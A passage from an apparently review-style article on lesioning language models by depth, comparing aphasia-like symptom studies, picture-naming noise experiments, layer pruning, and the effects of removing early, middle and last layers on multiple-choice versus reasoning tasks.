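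They added noise to one of the 40 layers at a time and left the image-processing part intact. The noise affected 10% to 100% of the residual stream's 5,120 dimensions, in ten steps. For each chosen dimension, it changed the connected weights in all seven matrices of the layer. They also used ten noise strengths, which made 4,000 settings in total, and ran each setting with 50 random seeds.

A classifier sorted the answers into seven categories. For a picture of a butterfly, they would include:

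| Category | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | "butterfly" |
| Semantic: related in meaning | "moth" |
| Formal: related in sound | "buttercup" |
| Mixed: related in both | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated | "table" |
| Nonword (neologism) | "flitterfly" |
| No response | an empty answer, a description or a statement of inability |

The classifier matched expert labels 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. Agreement was far higher than on the symptom battery, probably because a single word is much easier to classify than a paragraph.

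Early damage did more harm in this study too. Mean accuracy rose from 20.2% with damage at layer 0 to 71.9% with damage at layer 39, and the paper describes the rise as steady. The kinds of error also changed with depth. With noise in half of the dimensions, damage to layers 0–9 mostly led to no response. Semantic errors appeared mainly after damage to layers 17–29, and nonwords mainly after damage to layers 28–39 at high noise.

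Those ranges come from the paper's results section. Its discussion section gives layers 10–29 for semantic and mixed errors together, and layers 30–39 for nonwords. The combined range is wider partly because it includes mixed errors, which the results section places in layers 5–33. The comparisons below use the ranges from the results section because they are more specific. In relative depth, those ranges are about 44% to 74% for semantic errors and about 72% to the end for nonwords.

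These results conflict with those of the symptom battery in two ways. Most of the semantic range lies in the second half of the model, while the battery's semantic symptoms clustered in the first half. Late damage also clearly has effects, since the model misnamed 28% of the pictures even when the noise was in the last layer.

The kind of lesion may explain the effects of damage to late layers. Zeroing removes a layer's contribution, while strong noise corrupts it. At the highest noise level, σ = 2, the square of the random change to a weight averages four times the square of the weight. A model could do without a late layer's output and still fail when that layer adds a large random vector to the residual stream. Even so, with half of the dimensions affected, damage to layers 25–39 mostly left answers correct until the noise passed about σ = 1.6.

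A model's errors also depend on which units within a layer are damaged, not just on the layer, the amount of noise and the share of dimensions affected. The team mainly aimed to match the error profiles of 278 people with aphasia. For 97.8% of them, it found a combination of those three settings and a seed that matched at least six of the seven categories. At the same settings, the median result across seeds met that standard for only 55.8%.

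### Why the studies disagree about meaning

Unlike the battery's conversation prompts, picture naming calls for a one-word answer, so a model has no chance to write a grammatical sentence that means nothing. The picture also enters the language model as a series of vectors at the first layer. Damage there can garble both the picture and the instruction before the model starts choosing a word, which might explain the missing responses. These task differences could explain some of the disagreement, and testing this would require giving the same damaged model both tasks.

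The error categories also differ. In the naming study, a semantic error is a real word with a related meaning. The battery's semantic category is much broader. It includes nonwords, and two of its four early symptoms (unclear meaning and unclear target) have no counterpart in picture naming.

Counting nonwords as semantic errors, as the battery does, could reverse the naming result. Yang and colleagues report that nonwords made up 50% to 81% of errors at every layer. If this share counts missing responses as errors and covers the same settings as the mean accuracies, nonwords were at least 40% of all answers after damage to layer 0, where 79.8% of answers were wrong, and at most 23% after damage to layer 39, where 28.1% were wrong. The naming data would then probably show more semantic errors after damage to the first layer than after damage to the last.

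This also affects how to read the claim that nonwords are concentrated in late layers. The claim is about noise in half of the dimensions, and it rests on a heat map that, like the battery's depth map, doesn't show how common each error is compared with the others.

The two studies also classify sound errors differently. The battery counts them as phonological errors, while the naming study groups them with invented words as nonwords. Some of the nonwords that the naming study found after damage to late layers may therefore correspond to the battery's phonological symptoms, which peaked near 60% depth. One published example, "sassd" for a tractor, came from damage at 59% depth, but a single example cannot establish the link.

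Differences in severity could explain even more. Imagine a model in which no layer specialises in meaning, and layers differ only in how vulnerable they are. The effective damage is the strength of the lesion multiplied by the vulnerability of the layer. Say that the model answers correctly when the effective damage is below 3, makes semantic errors between 3 and 5, and collapses above 5. If the vulnerabilities are 8, 4 and 1 for an early, a middle and a late layer, the outcomes are:

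| Lesion strength | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4: semantic errors | 2: correct | 0.5: correct |
| 1 | 8: collapse | 4: semantic errors | 1: correct |
| 4 | 32: collapse | 16: collapse | 4: semantic errors |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the same model's "semantic layers" can appear at any depth, depending on how severely the experimenter damages it. Each lesion in the symptom battery damaged one matrix, while the naming study's noise affected all seven matrices in a layer. Both depth maps could be right if the battery's lesions in early layers were mild enough to leave classifiable mistakes and the naming study's noise there was too strong to leave any.

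Several details in the naming study fit this account. Noise in layers 30–39 produced a gradual change from correct answers to semantic errors and then to nonwords, so semantic errors can occur after late damage at some noise strengths. Early layers collapsed at lower severities. As the noise increased, the boundary of the no-response region moved from lower to higher layers, much as the collapse region does in the table. Mild early damage could also produce semantic errors. With noise in 10% of the dimensions of layer 4, the model called peas "corn".

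The fit is incomplete because severe early damage led to missing responses and severe late damage to nonwords, which looks like a difference in kind. Severity could still explain this difference if missing responses are the more extreme stage of failure, since late damage might never reach that stage. But the paper describes the order both ways. In one passage, nonwords appear at moderate noise and missing responses take over at the highest levels. In another, missing responses peak at intermediate severity and then decline as nonwords increase. If the second order is right, severity alone does not easily explain why late damage produces so many nonwords and so few missing responses.

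All three explanations may contribute. The categories and the severity of the lesions seem to matter most, because either could produce the apparent conflict even if the models handle meaning in the same way.

Independent evidence also gives reason to doubt that models process meaning at a single depth. Constituent-Aware Pooling, a method presented at EACL 2026, merges the vectors of the tokens in a word or phrase into one vector at a chosen layer. If the model had finished combining those tokens by that layer, merging them should do little harm. In experiments with the method, there was no single layer at which the model had finished, and the results suggest that models combine word meanings gradually over many layers. Some of the harm could come from the unfamiliar merged vectors themselves, but the result still makes it less surprising that semantic errors can follow damage at very different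 depths.

### Lesions that target a type of aphasia

Two other studies from 2026 tried to produce Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and lacks grammatical words, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. If grammar and meaning depended on separate depths, the lesions that produce the two types might fall in different layers.

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang and colleagues compared OLMo, an ordinary transformer, with OLMoE. Each of OLMoE's 16 layers has 64 alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token. The researchers trained copies of the models on transcripts from people with each type of aphasia and ranked the components by how strongly each component was involved in that training. They then disabled up to 2% of the components, starting with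 the highest ranked. Scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test fell steadily as the lesions grew, and fell further than after random lesions of the same size.

The study doesn't report results by depth, although every component it ranks belongs to a known layer. In OLMo, the components linked to Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia had very similar profiles on BLiMP, and the two kinds of lesion ended at similarly low clinical scores. The two kinds were more distinct in OLMoE.

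Its control also doesn't account for severity, because a targeted lesion and a random lesion of the same size lower the clinical scores by different amounts. With 2% of components disabled, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes" after the Broca lesion, but gave a normal reply after the random lesion. The one-word answer may be a sign of Broca-like speech, or it may be what a badly damaged model writes. A random lesion that lowered the clinical score as much as the Broca lesion did would help to distinguish the two.

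*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disables attention heads, the parallel units within the attention part of a layer, until a classifier judges the model's version of *Cinderella* or its sandwich-making instructions to be aphasic. It then restores as many heads as it can without losing that effect. The classifier has a separate category for output that looks like machine failure, so loops and stray symbols do not count as aphasia. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target.

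The layers in which these heads lie are not good evidence about depth. The search tests each head alone, ranks the heads by their effect, and disables them in that order. Many heads have no effect alone. In Llama 2 13B, for example, removing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the *Cinderella* answer unchanged. The method ranks tied heads from the first layer upward, so a search that runs out of effective heads starts disabling early ones. The paper warns that the layer positions in large lesions partly reflect this order. A plot of the heads by depth might therefore show an early cluster created by the sorting rule.

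The Broca and Wernicke lesions also overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, they shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and in total about three times as many heads as expected by chance. More important for depth maps, the type of aphasia rarely carried over to new prompts. On those prompts, the lesions usually still harmed the model's language, but the classifier found the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers.

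So a lesion can produce a recognisable kind of error on one prompt without disabling the corresponding general ability. Averaging over the symptom battery's 20 prompts or the naming test's 158 pictures gives some protection against mistaking such an error for a general loss. But an average can still depend on the kind of task, as picture naming shows.

### Matching lesions for total damage

All the depth results above compare lesions of equal size, meaning the same share of neurons, the same number of layers or the same noise setting. But lesions of equal size do different amounts of damage at different depths. If early lesions cause more grammatical errors, early layers may have a special role in grammar, or lesions there may simply do more damage overall.

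An experimenter could distinguish these claims by adjusting the lesion at each depth until all the lesions cause the same total damage, measured by KL divergence from the intact model on the same text or by the rise in perplexity. Late layers would usually need stronger lesions. If early lesions still produced more grammatical errors than equally damaging late ones, depth would affect the kinds of errors independently of total damage. If the failure profiles became the same, depth would determine only how much damage a lesion of a given strength does.

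Kong and colleagues already have most of what this comparison requires. They could clamp more neurons in Llama's last four layers until perplexity rises as much as it does after their lesion of the first four, then run the grammar tests and the eight other tests on both versions. The most convincing result would be another double dissociation, with the early lesion harming grammar more and the late lesion harming something else more. A difference on grammar alone would be weaker evidence, because perplexity is only one measure of total damage and the two lesions might not be equally severe.

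The picture-naming data would allow a similar comparison without new lesions. Yang and colleagues have 100 noise settings for each layer, so they could select the settings that leave about half of the pictures correctly named and compare the remaining errors across layers. If layer 5 and layer 35 produced the same mixture of semantic errors, nonwords and missing responses at that level, the apparent semantic band in the middle of the model would be an effect of severity. Different mixtures would mean that the depth of damage does affect the kind of error, at least for this task and this type of noise.

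Early and late lesions matched on perplexity can still have different effects, so it would be wise to repeat the comparison with a second measure. A late lesion strong enough to match an early one may also push the residual stream far outside its normal range. In some models, even removing a late layer completely may do less damage than a mild early lesion. The experimenter would then have to weaken the early lesion until the two match, which may leave too few errors to compare.

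## Removing whole layers, and the exception of the last one

Deleting a layer disables its attention and feed-forward parts together, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose which matrix to damage or how severely. Engineers popularized the method because a model with fewer layers is smaller and faster. They found that many models still worked after losing a surprising number of layers, especially deep ones. But studies that delete each layer in turn have found that the first layers are usually indispensable, and that the last layer often matters far more than those just before it.

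### How many layers a model can lose

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of consecutive layers that barely change the residual stream. For a block of n layers starting at layer l, they measured the angle between the stream that enters the block and the stream that leaves it:

d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = (1/π) arccos[(x_l · x_{l+n}) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_{l+n}‖)]

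Both vectors come from the last token of a text, the only position that can attend to the whole text. The angular distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A cosine of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10. A change in the vector's length does not affect the distance. For each n, the team averaged the distance over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side.

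They did this in seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and 32 to 80 layers. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as the deleted block grew, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the level of guessing. The point of collapse varied a lot between families:

| Model | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

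The often-repeated claim that a model can lose half its layers comes from tests of Llama 2, and means about 40 layers in the 80-layer version. Results were similar on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage.

### Removal with and without fine-tuning

Many of these scores come from models that received some training after the cut, which Gromov's team calls healing. The team trained small add-on matrices on at most 328 million tokens of web text, less than 0.02% of the about two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2 originally. Even with this little training, a model can adapt to the missing layers, so its score reflects what the remaining layers can learn to do. Only removal without healing is a lesion, because it tests how much the trained model needed the missing layers.

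In Llama 2 70B, the team compared its usual method with a simpler one, which deletes the deepest layers but spares the last:

| Layers removed | Healing | Question answering | Next-token prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block with the smallest angular distance | No | Holds up, then collapses | Collapses at about the same point |
| Block with the smallest angular distance | Yes | Slightly better | Worsens slowly and steadily |
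| Deepest layers except the last | No | Soon falls to near guessing | Worsens rapidly from the start |
| Deepest layers except the last | Yes | About as good as the usual method | About as good as the usual method |

Question answering barely depended on healing as long as the team used angular distance to choose which block to remove, so that part of the result also holds for lesions. Next-token prediction depended heavily on healing.

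The simpler method's failure without healing is evidence against the view that late layers do nothing. The similarity method also tends to choose deep blocks, but it can leave a few layers between the cut and the output, and those layers seem to matter. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, found something similar without any fine-tuning. Removing the last four layers of Mistral 7B raised perplexity from about 6 to 62. Removing four layers that barely change the direction of the residual stream raised it only to 8.2, although Mistral's most removable layers are also deep, at about 74% to 87% of depth. The effect of cutting from the end varies greatly between models. Perplexity rose from 5.5 to about 10 in Llama 2 7B, and from 13.5 to 2,467 in Qwen3.5-2B.

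Fine-tuning also repairs some abilities better than others. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers and then used fine-tuning to restore up to 90% of the original performance on multiple-choice tests, but much less on tasks that require the model to write out its reasoning. A fine-tuned model's multiple-choice score is therefore a poor measure of how badly removing the layers damaged it.

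### ShortGPT and the last layer

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored single layers in much the same way. Their Block Influence is one minus the average cosine between the stream entering a layer and the stream leaving it:

BI_l = 1 − E[(x_l · x_{l+1}) / (‖x_l‖ ‖x_{l+1}‖)]

Here E is an average over texts and all token positions. A low score means the layer barely changes the direction of the residual stream. The team deleted the lowest-scoring layers from two Llama 2 and two Baichuan 2 models, in most cases without further training. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the first eight layers they removed all lie between 68% and 94% of the model's depth.

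Removing nine layers lowered this model's average over 13 benchmarks from 47.8 to 41.2. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 45.4% to 44.0%, but its score on a summarisation test fell from 19.4 to 0.7. In a version of the same model with rounded weights, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8 and left MMLU accuracy at about 43%. MMLU accuracy can evidently stay almost the same when a model is severely damaged, so the flat part of Gromov's curves does not show that the models were intact.

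When Men and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, the first layers and the last were the costly ones. They then took the last layer of Llama 2 7B apart and measured perplexity on 100 samples from a collection of books:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention part | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward part | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

Nearly all the damage comes from the last layer's feed-forward part. This surprised the team, whose mathematical analysis of pre-norm models implies that layers should matter less with depth. They suggest that this part functions together with the unembedding matrix to turn the stream into a choice of token. The angular distances are consistent with this exception. In most of Gromov's models, blocks that included the last layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances of any blocks of their size, and the team advises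 against ever dropping that layer.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar exception in OLMoE, which activates eight experts per token. In six of the layers, the experimenters removed the experts with the most weight for each token. Removing the top three raised the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) by 0.214 nats in the last layer and by at most 0.061 in the other five. The median rise across tokens was below 0.02 nats at every tested depth, even with seven of the eight experts removed. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in the last layer, the correct token became at least about 14 times less probable.

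Removing attention from late layers seems to do little harm, at least on multiple-choice tests. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space parts, which carry information along the text in a running summary. Removing the state-space parts from the first third of the layers cut MMLU accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. Removing them from the last third cut it only to 53.8%, and removing attention from the last third cut it to 55.3%. The last third includes the last layer, but these removals left that layer's feed-forward part working.

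Basu and colleagues later found that Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, did not reliably predict the damage from removing single layers from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. When they removed eight layers from the Llama model, removing the deep layers selected by ShortGPT's method gave a perplexity of 23.8, while removing a set drawn mostly from layers 7 to 14, at 23% to 45% of depth, gave 14.6. But when they removed only four layers, ShortGPT's selection preserved more multiple-choice accuracy, 68.2% against 65.1%. Deep layers in this model therefore seem to matter more for predicting text than for choosing between given answers.

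Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, reports a similar problem with another measure of similarity between layers. In Qwen3-8B, that measure picked out layer 7 as the best one to delete, but deleting it raised perplexity by 9.6%. A test based on swapping layers picked out layer 17, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

### A few indispensable early layers

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) removed attention and feed-forward parts separately in Llama 3 8B and 70B and in Mixtral 8x7B, whose feed-forward parts each contain eight experts. They scored the models on six tests with fixed answer options.

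To allow for parts that back each other up, the team also estimated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The value of part i is its average contribution to accuracy over all possible sets S of other parts:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, and v(S) is the model's accuracy when only the parts in S are working. The 32 layers of Llama 3 8B have 64 parts, so an exact calculation would require testing 2^64 versions of the model. The team instead removed runs of at most four neighbouring parts. The estimate can therefore detect a nearby backup, but not one many layers away.

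Three parts of each model, which the team calls cornerstone layers, account for 29% to 38% of the total Shapley value. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when the model loses a single part.

| Model | Cornerstone parts | Average loss, cornerstone | Average loss, other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 36.7 | 0.9 |
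| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, two early expert parts | 23.5 | 1.3 |

Losing one cornerstone part usually reduces the Llama models' scores to the level of guessing. Mixtral stays above that level on five of the six tests, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that its experts make it less dependent on any one part. The OLMoE experiment gives this idea some support. Removing the three leading experts from OLMoE's first layer raised the loss by only 0.016 nats, although five active experts remained.

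Cornerstones are particular parts of a model, and the parts next to them may be dispensable. In Llama 3 70B, the feed-forward part of layer 3 is a cornerstone, but those of layers 1 and 2 are not. Shrestha and colleagues deleted whole layers one at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that deleting some early layers of Qwen 2.5 7B had minimal effect. They generally excluded layer 0 because deleting it gave such poor results. The depth of the most damaging deletions also varied with the model and the task.

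The last layer is not among the cornerstone layers, probably in part because the tests only require a model to rank a few given answers correctly. If removing the last layer distorts the probabilities of thousands of other tokens, the tests may not detect it.

### Deleting and swapping layers at every depth

Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn and swapped each adjacent pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. They ran the altered models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and measured the output probabilities directly. They recorded KL divergence, top-choice agreement and entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens.

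Without fine-tuning, the altered models kept 72–95% of the intact models' top predictions, and models with more layers tended to keep more. That range must either exclude the first layer or average over it, because deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic. The damaged model's entropy became very high, meaning it spread probability almost evenly over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one. Lad and colleagues think of this layer as an extension of the embedding.

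The middle layers were robust to both deletion and swapping, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. This makes sense if neighbouring layers make fairly independent additions to the stream, since the order of a sum doesn't matter. But swapping does little damage partly because both layers still run, so the result doesn't show that either is dispensable. In every pair Garcia tested, swapping the two layers did no more damage than overwriting one with a copy of the other.

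Sensitivity returned at the end of the network, but its degree varied by model. Swapping the last two layers of the Pythia models was about as catastrophic as disturbing the first layer, while the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues offer two reasons why GPT-2 is generally more robust. Its training included dropout, which switches off random units and so encourages the network to develop backups, and each of its layers holds fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. They did not test these explanations separately. The 2025 revision of their study also reports accuracy on three benchmarks, HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and LAMBADA. Interventions at the first and last layers generally caused a severe loss of accuracy, while accuracy held up after interventions at the layers between them.

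### The shape of the curve

The damage from deleting one layer is very high at the start of the network, falls steeply within the first few layers, stays low through most of the network, and often rises again at the very end. Two of the studies measured perplexity after such deletions in Llama 2 7B. Basu and colleagues used encyclopedia text, on which the intact model's perplexity was 5.47, and Men and colleagues used books, on which it was 7.60.

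| Layer deleted | Relative depth | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% or 3% | Catastrophic |
| 12, the cheapest | 39% | 0.22 |
| 31, the last | 100% | 5.77 |

Of the 31 layers that Basu's team could test, 21 each caused less than 0.5 in measured damage when removed. The figures come from two different texts, so they are only roughly comparable, but removing the last layer does more than ten times as much damage as removing any of those 21.

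The damage from removing a layer depends on how many later layers have to work with the altered residual stream and on how much the missing layer would have changed that stream. The first factor falls steadily to zero with depth, but the second does not, so the damage does not simply decline with depth. Removing an early layer does a lot of damage for both reasons. Layers from roughly 60% to 90% of depth tend to make small changes and have few layers after them, so removing them one at a time does little damage. The last layer has no later layers to disrupt, but it often makes a large change, and nothing after it can compensate for the loss.

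The rise at the end is much less uniform than the peak at the start. It is strong in Pythia and Llama 2 7B but weak in GPT-2, and it is clearer in probabilities than in multiple-choice scores. The low stretch in the middle applies only to single deletions. Deleting several of those layers together can do a lot of damage, as it did when nine were removed from Llama 2 7B.

### Why lesions beyond 70% caused so few symptoms

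Roll and colleagues found that lesions beyond about 70% of depth, a region that includes the last layer, had almost no effect on symptoms. They disabled one matrix at a time, while deleting a layer disables all seven. This difference explains why some of their lesions were mild, but it does not fully explain the result for the last layer. Completely disabling the gate, up or down matrix removes the whole feed-forward part, which in Llama 2 7B accounts for most of the damage from losing the last layer, so some of their lesions had nearly as large an effect as deleting that layer.

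However, such lesions form a small part of the depth map. If the map's ten bands are equally wide, the deepest band covers the last two layers of each 16-layer model and the last three of Gemma, and contains 154 severe lesions. Only 15 of these, about 10%, completely remove the feed-forward part of a last layer, so even a strong effect could disappear when averaged with the rest.

The two measures also capture different things. Perplexity rose from 7.60 to 12.35, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by 38%. But greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first, so a late lesion could make the model less confident almost everywhere and still leave much of its writing unchanged.

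Late deletions can change many of a model's predictions without producing aphasia-like text. Suppose a damaged model agrees with the intact one on 95% of top choices, the best figure in Lad's range. If the disagreements were independent, an 80-token response would have less than a 2% chance of being identical. Yet the new response could be just as fluent and sensible, in which case the symptom battery would record no symptoms.

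This does not remove the conflict for every model. The disruption at the end of Pythia was severe enough to probably show in generated text, though Roll's team did not test any Pythia models. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted layer 24 of Mistral 7B, at 77% of depth, repetition in the generated text rose sharply because the model kept rambling after giving a valid answer. A symptom battery would probably count that as inappropriate repetition. The 70% boundary may hold for lesions of single matrices in the five small models Roll's team studied, but it doesn't apply to whole-layer deletions in general.

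## Tasks and tests in which late layers are needed

Late layers seem to matter least on short tests, in which a model ranks a few given answers, chooses between two sentences or writes at most 80 tokens. Solving a mathematics problem can take hundreds or thousands of tokens, and a model that has lost one late layer may write all of them fluently and still get the answer wrong.

### The same questions with different scoring

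Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU under three scoring rules. Two of the rules use likelihood, taking the given answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Under the third, the model has to write its answer.

With likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and late layers also lowered accuracy substantially. The questions were the same, so a model could rank the right answer first but fail to produce it. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and coherence over long stretches of text. Some of it may arise because a written answer also has to be in a form that the scoring program recognises.

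The study covers several other tasks, with these results for single-layer removal:

| Task | Model | Scoring | Removals that did the most harm | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Early layers | About 30 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice mathematics) | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | Early layers, with some loss in the middle | About 6 |
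| Looking up a value by its key | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | First few layers | About 80 |
| Looking up a value by its key | LLaMA 1 7B | Likelihood | First two layers, with smaller losses at layers 8 and 10 | About 60 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Qwen3-8B | Written answer | Layers 6, 23 and 35 | Over 50 |
| GSM8K, step by step | Llama 3.1 8B | Written answer | Early and middle layers | About 60 |

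The three critical layers in Qwen3-8B lie at 17%, 66% and 100% of depth, so the only late one is the last layer. Disabling any one of a few attention heads in that layer cut accuracy by about 60 points, while disabling most heads made little difference. Men's team found that removing all the attention from the last layer of Llama 2 7B barely changed perplexity. The two findings come from different models and different tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

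Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning relies on middle and deep layers, but their Llama results fit this only partly. The paper describes that model's deeper layers as stabilising a result that forms mostly in the early and middle ones. Removing late layers did somewhat less damage to a distilled version of Llama, trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Putting the original model's attention output matrices back into the distilled model, one layer at a time, lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in early and middle layers and changed it little in late ones. The study supports the claim that written answers depend on more of the network better than it supports the claim that reasoning happens in the last third.

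### How small errors add up

To choose among four options, a model needs to get one ranking right. A 200-step derivation fails if any step is wrong. If each step is correct with probability p and the errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is p^n. Suppose a lesion lowers the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99%:

| Steps | Intact model | Lesioned model |
|---|---|---|
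| 1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 20 | 98% | 82% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% |

A multiple-choice test would hardly register this lesion, but it would ruin most of the long derivations.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found a gap of this kind in Mistral 7B. They removed either eight attention parts or eight feed-forward parts:

| Test | Intact | Without 8 attention parts | Without 8 feed-forward parts |
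|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five multiple-choice tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (short factual answers) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Average of five generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

They add a second mechanism, which operates within each step. In their measurements on another model, pruning a single layer usually changed the direction of the logits very little but could change the probabilities a lot, because the softmax function is exponential. Suppose the right token's logit is 2 higher than a wrong token's, and a lesion cuts the gap to 0.5. The right token still ranks higher, so a multiple-choice score does not change. But if the program samples from the probabilities, and all other tokens have negligible probability, the chance of picking the wrong token rises from 12% to 38%. Greedy decoding would still pick the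 right one.

Neither mechanism fully explains the table. Answers in NQ-Open are usually a few words long, which leaves little room for small errors to accumulate, yet the score fell from 27.9 to 2.0, so the damage to each step must sometimes be large. When He and colleagues removed four feed-forward parts from Qwen 2.5 7B, it still solved a sample word problem, but with eight removed it wrote "your and your" over and over.

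Shrestha and colleagues tested the compounding explanation directly. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scored either the single most probable digit or a freely written answer:

| Version of the model | Single digit | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 80% |
| Seven of 28 layers removed | 37% | 22% |
| Seven removed, then fine-tuned | 74% | 59% |

Compounding errors cannot explain the fall from 96% to 37%, because each answer is one token long. The model had lost much of its ability to do arithmetic. Having to write freely also reduced accuracy more after the lesion. The intact model kept 83% of its single-digit accuracy, while the lesioned model kept 59%. Fine-tuning brought that share back to 80%, so it seems to have repaired most of the added loss from writing freely, but much less of the loss in arithmetic.

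The formula also assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports that one pruned model roughly doubled the length of its reasoning on GSM8K, from 386 to 799 tokens, but lost only 1.9 points of accuracy. If every token had to be right, doubling the length would have done far more harm. Models can repeat and check their work, at least on easy problems. On AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder problems, the same model lost 14 points.

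### A late layer that arithmetic depends on

The clearest case of a necessary late layer is in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025). Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues zeroed each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in turn and tested the models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems. Removing certain layers cut accuracy by 60–80%. These critical layers were layer 23 in Qwen, at 85% of depth, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, at 48% and 58%.

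The team repeated the test on instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both models, and the same layers were critical in nearly all of them, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one set of weights. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the largest loss from removing a layer was only 10–30%, apparently excluding the few early layers the models needed to write coherent text.

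A fluency test would miss this damage, as one example shows. Qwen, with layer 23 removed, was asked how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. It set out the solution in three numbered steps and correctly found a rate of 0.4 pages per minute. It then calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, and concluded that the reading would take 30 hours. The grammar is fine and the method is right. The symptom battery used by Roll's team would probably have recorded no symptoms, so lesions beyond 70% of depth can destroy an ability while causing almost no aphasia-like symptoms.

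Shrestha and colleagues found that removing the same layer also made the model produce many more programs with unbalanced parentheses. They later tested bracket matching on its own by having the model supply one missing closing bracket. Removing seven layers reduced its accuracy from 85% to 40%.

In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) added mild noise to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one layer at a time. The most sensitive layer was an early one, layer 6, at 22% of depth. Noise there cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K by about a third, while noise in several later layers did no harm. But they used only 50 problems, and noise in some layers appeared to improve accuracy, which suggests that chance had a large effect. Mild noise also leaves most of a layer's contribution in place, so the lack of harm does not show that the model could do without those later layers.

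### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two such models, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and the 28-layer s1.1-7B. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU declined gradually. But its accuracy on AIME24, the 30 competition problems from 2024, dropped sharply after the first layer was removed and was near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

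Longer reasoning did not make up for the missing layers. With one layer removed, raising the token limit from 512 to 8,192 increased Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy from 35% to 45%, averaged over three methods of removal. With two layers removed, accuracy rose from 8% to 15%.

Two of the methods allow a comparison by depth. One uses Block Influence, which selected middle layers in these models, and the other removes layers near the end but keeps the last one. The figures below are for single removals followed by light fine-tuning. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

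| Model | Layer removed | Relative depth | MATH500 | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 57% | 88.0% | 44.4% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 97% | 92.6% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| s1.1-7B | 16 | 59% | 60.8% | 33.8% | 10.0% |
| s1.1-7B | 26 | 96% | 44.6% | 29.2% | 3.3% |

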